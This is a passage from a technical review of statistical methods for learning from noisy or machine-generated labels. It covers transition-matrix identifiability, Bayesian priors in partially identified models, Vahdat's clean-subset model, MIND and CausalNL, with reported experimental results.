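where r_j1 and r_j0 are the probabilities that annotator j says "1" when the truth is 1 or 0. For the expert with accuracy 0.9, a "1" becomes 1.125 and a "0" becomes −0.125. For an annotator with accuracy 0.6, the values are 3 and −2, which are also right on average but much noisier. With three annotators, the method uses M₁M₂ + M₁M₃ + M₂M₃ − 2M₁M₂M₃. This combination has the correct average too, and small mistakes in the estimated error rates cancel to first order. Egami and Shin prove that the resulting coefficient converges to the true one. They also prove that its confidence intervals are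 valid in large samples if the error in the estimated rates shrinks faster than n^(−1/4).

Egami and Shin first tested the method in a simulation based on 12,973 political advertisements, estimating how the tone of Facebook advertisements differs from that of television ones. The true coefficient was 1.314. With three labels per advertisement, majority voting overestimated it by 0.186 on average, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 1.8% of the time. The new method had a bias of 0.002 and a coverage of 94.8%. Even with 15 labels, majority voting had a coverage of only 53.8%. However, the simulation doesn't test the assumption that labels are independent given the true class and the features, because Egami and Shin generated them that way.

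The second experiment used real labels from language models on 1,412 online complaints about Chinese officials. Experts had coded every complaint, and a regression on their codes gave a coefficient of −1.039. Regressions on one model's labels at a time gave coefficients from −1.869 to −0.388. The new method gave −0.844 without any expert labels. Over 500 resamples, its 95% intervals contained the expert-based coefficient 86.2% of the time, compared with between 15.4% and 57.2% for the single models and 98.1% for a method that used 500 expert labels.

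A coverage of 86.2% is a large improvement, but it falls short of the nominal 95%. Possible reasons include correlated errors and the modest sample. Two of the three labels came from GPT-4 and GPT-4.1, although Egami and Shin themselves warn that errors are more likely to be correlated within a model family. With only three labels per complaint, the patterns of agreement can't show whether the errors were correlated here.

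For such cases, they propose grouping related models and treating each group's joint answer as a single label with more categories. Errors within a group can then depend on each other in any way, as long as at least three groups are independent. Other researchers relax the independence assumption further. According to Egami and Shin, Bouyamourn and Spirling (2026) extend the Dawid–Skene model to dependent annotators. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer allow any dependence, but they need outside information about each model's accuracy and obtain a range of possible values instead of a single estimate.

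When independence is in serious doubt, Egami and Shin recommend collecting expert labels for at least a small random sample. Researchers can use these labels to test directly whether the models' errors are correlated. They can also use them to correct the estimate so that it remains valid even if the errors are correlated. The machine labels then only make the estimate more precise.

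## One noisy label per example, transition matrices and a small clean set

Most training sets have only one label per example, so a modeller cannot estimate error rates from disagreements between annotators. The transition matrix must instead come from assumptions or from a few examples whose true classes someone has checked.

Collect the true class probabilities at input x in a vector p(x), and the probabilities of the recorded labels in a vector p̃(x). The sum over the hidden class becomes a matrix product:

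$$\tilde p(x)=T^{\top}p(x).$$

*Provably End-to-end Label-Noise Learning without Anchor Points* (2021) explains that if T has an inverse, a modeller who knows T can recover the true class probabilities from the noisy ones, p̃(x). An ordinary network trained on enough noisy labels estimates p̃(x), but T and the true class probabilities are both unknown.

### Many explanations for the same labels

If a photograph gets the label "dog" with probability 0.7, the true probability that it shows a dog depends on how often labels flip. The true probability is 0.7 if labels never flip, 0.833 if 20% flip in either direction (because 0.833 × 0.8 + 0.167 × 0.2 = 0.7), and 1 if 30% do. *Identifiability of Label Noise Transition Matrix* (Liu, Cheng and Zhang, 2022) gives another explanation with unequal rates, in which the true probability is 0.7, 10% of dogs are labelled cats and 23.3% of cats are labelled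 dogs. For three classes, *Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning* (Nguyen, Do and Carneiro, 2023) gives two transition matrices that produce identical noisy probabilities, although the most likely class has a true probability of 0.59 under one and 0.70 under the other.

All the explanations of 0.7 lead to the same decision, dog, but explanations of other noisy probabilities can lead to different decisions. In the earlier example, where 30% of dogs get the label "cat" and no cats get the label "dog", a photograph with a true dog probability of 0.6 had a noisy dog probability of 0.42. If the labels were error-free, 0.42 would mean that the photograph probably shows a cat.

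More photographs narrow the possibilities if they all share one matrix. In this example, the noisy probability of "dog" runs from 0 to 0.7 across the dataset. Let ρ be the share of dogs that get the label "cat". A photograph's true dog probability is its noisy probability divided by 1 − ρ, and it cannot exceed 1, so ρ is between 0 and 0.3. Every value in that range fits the labels equally well. The ambiguous photograph's true dog probability is therefore between 0.42 and 0.60, and dog is the right choice only if ρ is above 0.16. *Learning Noise Transition Matrix from Only Noisy Labels via Total Variation Regularization* (2021) states the general rule that, if the classifier is flexible enough, a matrix is feasible whenever each noisy probability vector is a weighted average of its rows.

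### What the prior does

Bayes' rule still applies here, but it cannot supply the missing information. Suppose a modeller gives the three symmetric explanations of 0.7 prior probabilities of 0.1 (no flips), 0.6 (20% flips) and 0.3 (30% flips). Each explanation assigns the same probability to any sequence of noisy labels, so the likelihood multiplies all three priors by the same number. After a million labels, the posterior is still 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, and the averaged probability of dog is 0.87.

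Gustafson (2005), in *On Model Expansion, Model Contraction, Identifiability and Prior Information*, describes this for any model whose parameters can be rearranged into a part φ that determines the distribution of the data and a part λ that does not affect it. Then

$$p(\lambda\mid\varphi,\text{data})=p(\lambda\mid\varphi).$$

We can still learn about λ indirectly from the data, because φ may restrict its range, as the ceiling of 0.7 restricted ρ to at most 0.3. Within that range, the prior determines the shape of the posterior. Credible intervals therefore stop shrinking at some positive width, as Gustafson (2011) points out in *On the Behaviour of Bayesian Credible Intervals in Partially Identified Models*.

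A modeller may make this choice without noticing, for example by putting a uniform prior on ρ and an independent uniform prior on the true dog probability of each of m photographs. Once the noisy probabilities are known, the posterior density of ρ is proportional to (1 − ρ)^(−m) up to the limit of 0.3. With ten photographs, the density is 35 times as high at 0.3 as at 0. Ten uniform draws probably include one close to 1, so these neutral-looking priors together amount to a belief that at least one photograph is almost certainly a dog.

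A well-founded prior still adds information that the noisy labels don't contain. For example, someone who has worked with a labelling company for years knows roughly how often its staff make mistakes. *Semi-parametric Bayesian Partially Identified Models based on Support Function* (2012) treats such a prior as a statement of assumptions, which are stronger when the prior is more concentrated.

Gustafson's 2005 paper tests how much a rough prior can help. Two imperfect tests classify 2,000 people as exposed or unexposed, and the aim is to estimate the share who are truly exposed. This is the Dawid–Skene model with two annotators, which are too few to identify its parameters. Splitting the population into two groups with different exposure rates makes the model identifiable. Gustafson compared the models with and without this split in simulations where the groups' exposure rates differed by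 7 percentage points. The priors on each test's accuracy were Beta(18, 4), with a mean of 0.82, and Beta(10, 1), with a mean of 0.91. The tests' true accuracies lay between 0.75 and 0.90 in the first setting and between 0.65 and 0.95 in the second.

| Model and prior on accuracy | Error, first setting | Coverage | Error, second setting | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not identifiable, Beta(18, 4) | 0.019 | 100% | 0.076 | 4% |
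| Not identifiable, Beta(10, 1) | 0.037 | 100% | 0.054 | 91% |
| Identifiable, uniform | 0.064 | 93% | 0.133 | 23% |
| Identifiable, Beta(18, 4) | 0.021 | 98% | 0.072 | 6% |

Errors are root-mean-square, and coverage is for nominal 80% intervals. In both settings, the non-identifiable model with a crude prior gave smaller errors than the identifiable model with a uniform prior. Gustafson concludes that here "the key to successful inference is a reasonable prior". But the 4% coverage should worry anyone relying on the intervals. In the second setting, one test wrongly flags 35% of unexposed people. The prior makes such a poor test improbable, so the posterior concentrates on estimates that count many of the false positives as real exposure.

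When Gustafson instead drew the true parameters from the same prior the analyst used, the intervals had about the right coverage, as theory requires. Like the optimality of the posterior predictive, this guarantee holds on average over the prior. Gustafson later examined, in *Bayesian Inference in Partially Identified Models* (2011), whether the posterior's shape inside the feasible range is worth reporting. In an example about patients who don't take their assigned treatment, using the posterior instead of the prior truncated to that range raised the typical density at the true value by about 18%. Information in the data beyond the location of the range accounted for a rise of only 2.4%. In a second example, with uniform priors, the posterior was flat across the range whatever the data.

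There are less committal ways to use a prior. *Parameter Restrictions for the Sake of Identification* (2020) discusses a normal prior centred on an identifying assumption, which makes large violations improbable but not impossible. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inference for Partially Identified Discrete Response Models* (2026) puts the posterior on the feasible set itself. For the ambiguous photograph, that approach would give a dog probability between 0.42 and 0.60 and leave the class undecided. It can also reveal that the feasible set is empty, which means the model is wrong. For instance, if a modeller assumes symmetric flips of at least 20%, no noisy-label probability can exceed 0.8, so an observed value of 0.9 would rule out the model.

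### Assumptions that single out one matrix

Narrowing "any matrix" to "ρ is at most 0.3" relied on the assumption that the noise does not depend on the input. Otherwise, each photograph could have its own error rates, and the ceiling of 0.7 elsewhere in the dataset would not constrain the rates for this one. The assumption leaves only one matrix to estimate, but as the example shows, a range of matrices can still fit the data.

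An anchor point is an input whose true class is certain. At an anchor for dog, p(x) has a one in the dog position and zeros elsewhere, so p̃(x) is the dog row of T. One anchor per class therefore determines the whole matrix. With two classes, the dog anchor doesn't have to be known in advance, because it is the photograph with the highest noisy probability of "dog". In the example, the existence of an anchor fixes ρ at 0.3, the largest feasible value.

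If there is no anchor, this estimate of the flip rate is too high. When labels flip at a rate of 0.2 and the clearest dog in the dataset has a true probability of 0.9, its noisy probability is 0.74, and treating it as an anchor gives a flip rate of 0.26. The method also needs good estimates of the noisy probabilities. A network that has memorised its training labels assigns each one a probability near 1, so the estimated flip rates are near 0 even when the labels are noisy.

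With two classes, the flip rates can be identified under a weaker condition than anchor points. Liu, Cheng and Zhang show that finding these rates is equivalent to finding the proportions in a mixture, a known problem that has a unique solution under irreducibility. For dog and cat photographs, irreducibility means that neither class's distribution contains the other's as a component. Zhang, Tian and Li (2026), in *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood*, construct a case that shows why something like irreducibility is necessary. They mix a small share of class 0 into the distribution of class 1 and adjust the noise rates to compensate, which leaves the distribution of the observed data unchanged. Irreducibility excludes the mixed version. *Learning Noise Transition Matrix from Only Noisy Labels via Total Variation Regularization* uses a related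 rule, picking the "cleanest" class probabilities that fit, which are those that are not a noisy version of another candidate. The choice is unique if every class has prototypes, inputs that clearly belong to it.

A different route is to restrict the class distributions. Zhang, Tian and Li assume that the true class probabilities follow a softmax of a linear function of fixed features g(x):

$$p(y=k\mid x)\propto\exp\big(\gamma_k+\beta_k\cdot g(x)\big).$$

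With two classes and one feature, the model of the true label is a logistic curve that runs from 0 to 1. Label noise compresses the curve so that it levels off above 0 and below 1, and these two levels give the two flip rates. Fitting the curve can recover the levels even if no input comes close to them, so the method doesn't need anchors. Zhang, Tian and Li prove that this structure identifies the noise rates and the true class probabilities as long as the features are not linearly dependent. They fit the model by EM, with a weighted logistic regression as the M step.

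The model also attributes plateaus with other causes to label noise. If the true probability of a dog levels off at 0.7 because some photographs are too dark for anyone to tell, the model will infer that 30% of dogs are mislabeled. A deep network trained end to end can represent both a logistic curve and one with a plateau, so the argument needs features that are fixed beforehand. For images, Zhang, Tian and Li suggest taking these features from a pretrained network.

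### When every input has its own matrix

Liu, Cheng and Zhang prove that three is the minimum number of noisy labels that identifies T(x) at a single input, if the labels are independent given the true class and come from the same full-rank matrix. Nguyen and colleagues require 2C − 1 labels for C classes, which is three for two classes, 19 for ten, and 1,999 for the thousand classes of the WebVision dataset.

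Both results are presented as necessary and sufficient, and they differ because Nguyen and colleagues do not assume full rank. Under the general form of Kruskal's theorem, which Liu, Cheng and Zhang use, m labels suffice when their Kruskal ranks add up to at least 2C + m − 1. At full rank, the ranks of three labels add up to 3C, which is always enough. If the modeller assumes only that no two classes have the same row, each label is guaranteed a Kruskal rank of only 2, so the condition becomes 2m ≥ 2C + m − 1, or m ≥ 2C − 1.

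*InstanT* (2023), a paper on semi-supervised learning, repeats the three-label theorem and concludes that more than three labelled examples per class make T(x) identifiable. But labels on different photographs count as repeated labels only if the photographs share a true class and a transition matrix. Several methods assume this about close neighbours. Liu, Cheng and Zhang cite a check in which more than 99% of inputs had the same true class as their two nearest neighbours when the features came from a network trained on clean labels, and around 80% when the network was trained on noisy ones. Nguyen and colleagues generate extra labels from each input's neighbours and then run EM. The generated labels are not new observations, so the result depends on the assumption that similar inputs get similar labels.

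Features of the input can also serve as extra labels if they are independent of each other given the true class. CausalNL, discussed below, builds on a related idea. According to Liu, Cheng and Zhang, ten classes need ten such features when all inputs share one matrix, and 39 when the inputs fall into two hidden groups with different matrices. In their CIFAR-10 experiment with 30% class-dependent noise, the average error in an entry of the estimated matrix was 0.145 with features from a network trained on the noisy labels, and 0.037 with features designed to be more independent. Real features may never be independent enough to satisfy the theorem.

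### A trusted subset

Checking some labels by hand removes the ambiguity more directly. In a random sample with known true classes, the share of dogs recorded as each class estimates the dog row of T. A thousand checked images in ten equal classes give 100 images per row, so the standard error of a 20% error rate is 0.04. With the same thousand images in a hundred classes, it is 0.13. A matrix that depends on the input needs far more checked images.

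The standard dataset of this kind is Clothing1M, which Xiao, Xia and colleagues introduced in *Learning from massive noisy labeled data for image classification* (2015). It has about a million clothing pictures from shopping websites, with labels in 14 classes taken automatically from the surrounding text, and a much smaller set labelled by hand. *Toward Robustness against Label Noise in Training Deep Discriminative Neural Networks* (Vahdat, 2017) describes Xiao and colleagues' model as using hidden binary variables to indicate whether a label is wrong. Vahdat adds that training this model required oversampling the clean pictures, because the network infers the hidden labels badly early in training.

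Vahdat's own model is for photographs that show several objects at once. With 73 possible objects, a photograph has 2⁷³ possible sets of true labels, too many to sum over one by one. The recorded labels are words from captions or user tags, and these overlap ("cat", "kitten") or tend to occur together ("road", "car"). Vahdat therefore uses an undirected graph, in which a link between two variables carries a score instead of a conditional probability. Here y and ỹ are lists of zeros and ones, and h is a set of extra hidden variables that captures which words go together:

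$$p(y,\tilde y,h\mid x)\propto\exp\big(a(x)\cdot y+b(x)\cdot\tilde y+c\cdot h+y^{\top}W\tilde y+h^{\top}W'\tilde y\big).$$

A convolutional network computes a(x) and b(x) from the image. The graph has no links among the true labels or between y and h, so once x and ỹ are known, the true labels are independent of each other:

$$p(y_i=1\mid x,\tilde y)=\sigma\big(a_i(x)+W_i\cdot\tilde y\big),$$

where σ is the logistic function and W_i is row i of W. The log odds of each object are a score from the image plus a score from the recorded words. The E step is therefore exact and cheap. The difficulty moves to the normalising constant, which Vahdat handles by sampling, at a cost of 8% to 16% more training time for a ResNet-50 network.

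The training objective adds the average of log p(ỹ | x) over the noisy images to the average of log p(y, ỹ | x) over the clean ones. Because the clean set is smaller and is averaged separately, each clean image has more weight than a noisy one. In Vahdat's main experiment, a fifth of the training images were clean, so each had four times the weight of a noisy image.

Vahdat then changes the ELBO. A second model, which never sees the images, learns from the clean subset how the recorded words relate to the true labels. This auxiliary model is a restricted Boltzmann machine with 200 hidden variables. For the noisy images, the new objective is

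$$\log p(\tilde y\mid x)-\mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,p(y,h\mid x,\tilde y)\big)-\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,p_{\text{aux}}(y,h\mid\tilde y)\big).$$

The log odds of the best q are a weighted average of the two models' log odds, with weight α/(1 + α) on the auxiliary model. Vahdat lowered α from 40 to 5 during training, so the auxiliary model's weight fell from 98% to 83%. For any positive α, this bound is no tighter than the ELBO. Vahdat accepts that because the aim is to predict true labels, not recorded ones.

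### How much of the gain comes from the clean labels

The main experiment used COCO, a collection of photographs with captions and carefully checked object labels. Vahdat took the 1,000 most common caption words as noisy labels for 87,000 training images and revealed the true labels for 20% of the images. A harder version replaced the captions with tags from the photo-sharing site Flickr. The scores below are for ResNet-50 on large images. They show mean average precision in per cent, which measures how well the network ranks images for each object.

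| Training method | Caption words | Flickr tags |
|---|---|---|
| True labels for all images | 78.38 | 78.38 |
| Caption words only, matched to objects by hand | 64.13 | not reported |
| No links between true and noisy labels | 73.19 | 67.84 |
| Links, without h | 73.23 | 67.22 |
| Links and h | 74.04 | 67.33 |
| Links and h, with b independent of the image | 75.00 | 67.57 |
| As in the row above, with α = 0 | 56.53 | 58.74 |

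With caption words, the best version beat training on the noisy labels alone by 10.9 points, but it also used 17,000 sets of true labels that the baseline didn't have. Vahdat does not report the obvious control, a network trained only on the clean fifth.

The other rows give some indirect evidence. The version without links between true and noisy labels already gains 9.1 of the 10.9 points. Its classifier learns from the clean labels, both directly and through the auxiliary model, but part of its gain may come from the noisy labels. The auxiliary model uses them to infer labels for the noisy images, and they also shape the image features, because one network computes both a(x) and b(x). With Flickr tags, the version without links was the best on large images, but on small images the links added as much as three points. The links and hidden variables thus help in most of the tests, but they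 seem to account for the smaller part of the gain.

The last row counts most against the simple Bayesian argument. Setting α to zero restores the ordinary ELBO, with the clean images still in the objective, and the score drops to 56.53, well below training on the noisy words alone. Maximising the ELBO evidently led to hidden variables that explained the captions but did not match the objects. Making b independent of the image improved the score with captions, even though it assumes that the image affects the recorded words only through the true labels. This is surely false for captions, since people leave out things in the background. Vahdat suggests that this version works better because the model then has to use the true labels to predict the words.

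The image model appears to contribute something of its own. On the noisy training images, the auxiliary model alone scored 49.4 at inferring the true labels, and q reached 69.4 by the end of training.

Vahdat also tested a simpler version on CIFAR-10 with artificial noise and no clean images, but with an auxiliary model that matched the true transition matrix. At 50% noise, this version reached 84.3% test accuracy, compared with 80.2% for plain cross-entropy and 80.0% for the standard correction, which passes a network's output through the same true matrix. Across the five noise levels from 10% to 50%, the standard correction never beat cross-entropy by more than 1.3 points, so even a perfect matrix may help little. Vahdat's method looked even better at recovering the training images' true labels, scoring 88.1% against 83.1% for the standard correction at 50% noise, but q uses the recorded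 label as well as the image, while Vahdat scored the other networks on the image alone.

### Errors made by automatic annotators

Pretrained models now produce many of the labels that people used to write, and their mistakes are systematic. Ren (2026), in *MIND*, gives the example of models that label 3D scans of rooms and go wrong on the same kinds of places each time, such as thin objects or surfaces without texture. One matrix for the whole dataset is too coarse for this, and a separate matrix for each point is impossible to estimate. Ren takes a middle course and builds each T(x) from a small number of shared matrices:

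$$T(x)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\omega_k(x)\,T^{(k)}.$$

Each T^(k) describes one type of error, and the weights ω_k(x), which sum to one, give the probability that input x is subject to that error. With 16 matrices and 13 classes, there are 2,704 entries to estimate, regardless of the number of inputs. To get the weights, MIND splits the network's feature vector into K equal blocks and measures how active each block is. An extra term in the loss pushes the blocks to represent different things.

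Ren states a theorem that the matrices and weights are identifiable. It assumes that each type of error has a region of feature space where only that type occurs, and that each matrix has full rank and is diagonally dominant, so that correct labels outweigh errors. This is an anchor condition for error types but not for true classes, and the theorem seems to need a further assumption about the classes. With one error type (K = 1), the region is the whole space, so the theorem would make ordinary class-dependent noise identifiable. But flip rates of 0, 0.2 and 0.3 all give diagonally dominant matrices of full rank and can all fit a dataset whose noisy probabilities stay between 0.3 and 0.7.

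In practice, MIND fills that gap with the classifier's own predictions. It estimates T^(k) by counting how often the annotator recorded class j when the classifier predicted class i, weighted by ω_k. This works if the classifier has not learned the annotator's mistakes. If the annotator labels every railing a chair and the classifier has learned to do the same, the two agree and the count shows no error.

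The experiments suggest that classifiers avoid some of the mistakes. On CIFAR-100 with 40% instance-dependent noise, MIND reached 46.2% accuracy, against 31.6% for cross-entropy and 43.5% for an earlier method that estimates a matrix for each input. MIND's matrix error was about half that of the earlier method. Ren also trained networks on room scans from the S3DIS dataset, with labels from an annotator model that was wrong about 40% of the time. MIND scored 40.6 on the overlap between predicted and true regions, averaged over classes, compared with 39.4 for the best competitor, a co-training method called CA2C, and 33.2 for cross-entropy.

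With a single matrix in place of 16, MIND's score fell to 34.1, barely above cross-entropy. Class-dependent noise was therefore the wrong model for this annotator, and letting the matrix vary improved the score. The loss term that separates the feature blocks also contributed to the improvement, since without it the version with 16 matrices scored 37.4, below CA2C.

Ren also applied MIND to labels from OpenSeg, a vision-language model that had not been trained on these rooms. OpenSeg scored 43.2, a network retrained on its labels with cross-entropy scored 44.2, CA2C scored 48.4 and MIND scored 51.3. MIND used no clean labels here, so its improvement, unlike Vahdat's on COCO, cannot come from a trusted subset.

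## CausalNL, a variational autoencoder with a hidden true label

MIND lets the error rates vary with the input and requires no clean labels, but it depends on a classifier that avoids some of the annotator's mistakes. The images may also provide information about the true labels. If photographs of dogs and photographs of cats form separate clusters, an algorithm can find the clusters without any labels and use the noisy labels only to name them. Yao, Liu and colleagues turned this idea into a method called CausalNL in *Instance-Dependent Label-Noise Learning under Structural Causal Models* (2021). CausalNL assumes that the true label generates the image, and it fits the resulting graph with a variational autoencoder.

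### Variational autoencoders

An autoencoder is a pair of neural networks. The encoder compresses an image x into a short list of numbers z, and the decoder tries to redraw the image from z. The variational autoencoder, or VAE, which Kingma and Welling introduced in 2013, treats z as a latent variable with a standard normal prior, so that the decoder defines a likelihood p(x | z). Because the evidence is then an intractable integral over z, the encoder supplies an approximate posterior. It takes x and returns a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each coordinate of z, which together define a Gaussian q(z | x). The ELBO for one image is

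$$\mathbb E_{q(z\mid x)}\big[\log p(x\mid z)\big]-\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

The reconstruction term is higher when z contains enough detail to redraw the image, and the KL term penalizes that detail. The penalty for each coordinate is ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − log σ²), which is 0.82 when μ = 1 and σ = 0.5. It is zero when μ = 0 and σ = 1, and a coordinate with those values for every image carries no information. During training, the algorithm draws z as μ + σε, where ε is standard normal noise, so that gradients can pass through μ and σ to the encoder.

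*A Deep Generative Model for Semi-Supervised Classification with Noisy Labels* (Langevin, Mehlman and colleagues, 2018) added a hidden true label to a VAE and connected it to the recorded label by a single transition matrix. A popular semi-supervised VAE had an extra classification loss whose weight had no basis in the model. Langevin and colleagues showed that symmetric noise with rate ε over C classes produces the same loss, with weight log(1 − ε) − log(ε/(C − 1)). For ten classes, the weight is 3.6 at 20% noise, 2.2 at 50%, and zero at 90%, where the label carries no information. They tested the model on gene-expression data from two types of brain cell. Its advantage over the semi-supervised VAE grew with the difference between the two types' error rates.

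### CausalNL's graph and objective

CausalNL lets the errors depend on the image. In its graph, the true label y and a latent style z generate the image x, and then x and y together generate the recorded label ỹ. Yao and colleagues illustrate this with photographs of house numbers. The digit on the plate is y, and z covers things like lighting, viewpoint and font. An annotator looks at the photograph and records a digit, which may be wrong. The joint distribution is

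$$p(x,\tilde y,y,z)=p(y)\,p(z)\,p(x\mid y,z)\,p(\tilde y\mid y,x),$$

with a uniform prior on y and a standard normal prior on z. Four networks fit this model: an image decoder for p(x | y, z), a noise decoder for p(ỹ | y, x), an ordinary classifier that serves as q(y | x), and an encoder for q(z | y, x). Only the classifier is necessary at test time. The ELBO has four terms:

$$\mathbb E_q[\log p(x\mid y,z)]+\mathbb E_q[\log p(\tilde y\mid y,x)]-\mathrm{KL}\big(q(y\mid x)\,\|\,p(y)\big)-\mathbb E_q\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid y,x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)\big].$$

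The image term, log p(x | y, z), is higher when the decoder can reconstruct the image from y and z, so it favours a y that helps describe the image. The label term, log p(ỹ | y, x), trains the noise decoder to predict the recorded label. Because it averages over q(y | x), it also moves the classifier towards classes that make the recorded label likely. With a uniform prior, the KL term for y equals log C minus the entropy of the classifier's prediction, so it discourages overconfidence by pushing each prediction towards an even split across the classes. The KL term for z limits how much information z can carry about the image, including its class. Yao and colleagues restrict z to 25 dimensions for CIFAR-10 to leave some of the description to y.

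### What the images can reveal

Whether images help depends on the direction of the arrow between x and y. When y causes x, the distribution of images is a mixture with one component per class. Suppose cats and dogs are equally common, and some feature of the photographs is normally distributed with mean −2 for cats, mean +2 for dogs and standard deviation 1 for both. The unlabelled photographs then form two humps. If we fit a normal curve to each, we can calculate that a photograph with a value of 0.5 belongs to the right-hand hump with probability 0.88.

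When x causes y, the distribution of x no longer provides this help. For example, if a clinic labels patients as obese when their body mass index is above 30, we can't infer that threshold from the distribution of body mass indices.

Yao and colleagues illustrate the favourable case with a toy dataset of two interlocking crescents and 45% wrong labels. With z limited to a single number, CausalNL recovers both crescents, while two existing methods fail. Photographs are harder, because the clusters that best explain the pixels may not match the object classes. Ships, aircraft and birds often have blue backgrounds, so grouping images by background may help a model reconstruct the pixels more than grouping them by object.

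Yao and colleagues also argue that modelling the images helps to identify the transition matrix T(x). The help is limited. Suppose the images have revealed, correctly, that a photograph shows a dog with probability 0.9, and that photographs like it get the label "dog" 74% of the time. Let a be the chance that a dog gets the label "cat", and b the chance of the reverse. The data require

$$0.9\,(1-a)+0.1\,b=0.74.$$

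Setting both rates to 0.2 solves this equation, but so do a = 0.18 with b = 0 and a = 0.29 with b = 1. For an ambiguous photograph, then, knowing the class probabilities is not enough to determine T(x). But a classifier that has learned those probabilities from the images does not need T(x).

### Cluster names and co-teaching

The ELBO doesn't determine which class name belongs to which cluster, even if the clusters are perfect. Suppose we swap "cat" and "dog" everywhere y appears in a fitted CausalNL model (the classifier, the encoder for z and both decoders). The image term, the label term and the KL term for z are all averages over y, so the swap only changes the order in which the classes are summed. The KL term for y stays the same because its prior is uniform. The ELBO is therefore unchanged, but the classifier now labels cats as dogs and dogs as cats. With ten classes, there are 10!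 = 3,628,800 ways to assign the names. A random assignment gets one name right on average, so even a perfect clustering would have an expected accuracy of 10%.

As in the Dawid–Skene model, requiring correct labels to be more common than errors would determine which hidden class corresponds to which label, but CausalNL's noise decoder is a network without this restriction.

Yao and colleagues recognise that y may end up as only a cluster number, and they add co-teaching (Han and colleagues, 2018) to prevent this. Co-teaching trains two classifiers side by side. On each batch, each classifier selects the examples whose recorded labels give it the lowest loss, because networks tend to learn correct labels before wrong ones. The other classifier then trains on these examples with ordinary cross-entropy. If 40% of the labels are wrong, each classifier eventually selects about 60% of the batch.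 CausalNL therefore takes the average noise rate as an input, although it may not be possible to estimate this rate from noisy labels alone.

Since no other part of CausalNL connects y to the class names, the method cannot work without co-teaching or a substitute. Co-teaching assumes that a low loss indicates a correct label, an assumption the graph does not contain. Instance-dependent noise can break this assumption. If annotators always mistake one breed of cat for a dog, the error is a pattern that the network may learn early. *Rethinking the Value of Labels for Instance-Dependent Label Noise Learning* (Deng, Zhang and Zhang, 2023) gives this as a reason why methods that select low-loss examples struggle with such noise.

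### A classifier that ignores the recorded label

In the photograph example, the posterior probability of dog is 0.69 given the label "cat" and 0.97 given the label "dog". CausalNL's q(y | x) does not take the label as an input, so it assigns dog the same probability in both cases. Yao and colleagues left the label out because test images have no labels. They expect the resulting error to be small because an image usually contains enough information to determine its class.

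In a footnote, they describe an alternative that avoids this approximation by learning q(y | x, ỹ) and then averaging it over the labels that x is likely to receive. In the example, the average is 0.74 × 0.97 + 0.26 × 0.69 = 0.90, the correct class probability.

Ignoring the label makes the ELBO loose, which biases the learned parameters. For example, a dataset might contain only such photographs, half with a dog probability of 0.9 and half with a cat probability of 0.9. The true flip rate is 0.2, and the image model's class probabilities are correct. The table gives the label-dependent part of the objective per photograph, with q optimized for each noise model.

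| Noise model | Log evidence | Gap | ELBO | q for the likelier class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip rate 0.20 (the truth) | −0.573 | 0.060 | −0.633 | 0.95 |
| Flip rate 0.29 | −0.585 | 0.026 | −0.611 | 0.93 |
| Label depends on x but not on y | −0.573 | 0 | −0.573 | 0.90 |

Of all constant flip rates, 0.29 gives the highest ELBO, even though it fits the labels less well than the true rate. At a higher flip rate, the posterior depends less on the labels, so a q that doesn't depend on them is closer to it. Training would therefore overestimate the noise by almost half, even with unlimited data. The bias vanishes when the class is obvious from the image, because the label then doesn't change the posterior. It persists on ambiguous images, which annotators are also more likely to mislabel.

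### Posterior collapse

The noise model in the bottom row has the highest ELBO of the three. It gives a probable dog the label "dog" 74% of the time, whatever y is. CausalNL's graph allows this because the arrow from x to ỹ lets a flexible network predict the labels directly from the image. The fit is perfect and the gap is zero, but the classifier no longer learns anything from the recorded labels through the ELBO. This can't happen in the model of Langevin and colleagues, which has no arrow from x to ỹ, so the image can affect the label only through y.

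The hidden label can also stop carrying information about the image. This is called posterior collapse, and it means that the approximate posterior of a latent variable equals its prior for every input. It happens when the decoder can reconstruct the data equally well without the variable, because the KL term is lowest when the approximate posterior equals the prior.

CausalNL's image decoder doesn't need y if z records the class. The KL term for y then pushes every prediction towards 10% per class. Keeping z small is meant to prevent this. The limit is tight for the crescents, where z is a single number that has to record the position along the curve. It is much looser for photographs, where z has 25 continuous numbers and identifying one of ten classes takes only 3.3 bits. For photographs, co-teaching is probably the stronger safeguard, because its cross-entropy loss directly trains the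 classifier to predict particular classes.

The style z can also collapse if the reconstruction term has too little weight relative to the KL terms. The decoder then produces one typical image per class, and y becomes the index of a cluster of images with similar pixels.

The weight of the reconstruction term in CausalNL is partly arbitrary. The ELBO includes the log probability of the pixels, but Yao and colleagues use an L1 loss, the absolute difference between the image and its reconstruction. Apart from a constant, this is the negative log probability under a Laplace distribution with a scale of 1. That scale implies an average error of 1, which is the full difference between black and white if pixel values run from 0 to 1. If the average error were actually 0.1, fitting the scale to the data would give the reconstruction term ten times as much weight.

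The training procedure departs from the derivation in other ways too. The derivation averages over y, but Yao and colleagues treat the encoders as deterministic and drop the average from the KL term for z. The classifier's output goes straight into the other networks. If that output is a set of probabilities instead of one sampled class, the loss may no longer be a bound on the evidence. The noise decoder also receives the reconstructed image, whereas the graph uses the real one. Training minimises the negative ELBO plus the co-teaching loss, so the method's accuracy could come from either term.

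### The 2021 results and later reruns

Yao and colleagues added instance-dependent noise to four image datasets, using a procedure by Xia and colleagues (2020). On CIFAR-10 with 20% noise, CausalNL reached 81.47% accuracy and the best baseline 81.03%. With 50% noise, CausalNL reached 67.39% and the best baseline 50.43%. On Clothing1M, the dataset of web clothing pictures, CausalNL reached 72.24% and the best baseline 70.97%. Yao and colleagues took these improvements as a sign that y is a cause of x in the datasets.

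The main paper has no ablation that removes the image decoder or the noise decoder. It also leaves out two relevant baselines, PTD and DivideMix. PTD is Xia and colleagues' method for the noise their procedure generates, and DivideMix is a 2020 method that scored far higher than CausalNL in later comparisons.

CausalNL's baselines were also weak. With 20% noise, plain cross-entropy scored 75.81% in the 2021 paper, but 86.04% three years later when Lin, Yao and Liu, two of whom had worked on CausalNL, repeated the comparison in *Learning the Latent Causal Structure for Modeling Label Noise*. Data augmentation may explain part of the difference, since the 2021 paper used random crops and flips for CausalNL but ran the baselines with their original authors' settings.

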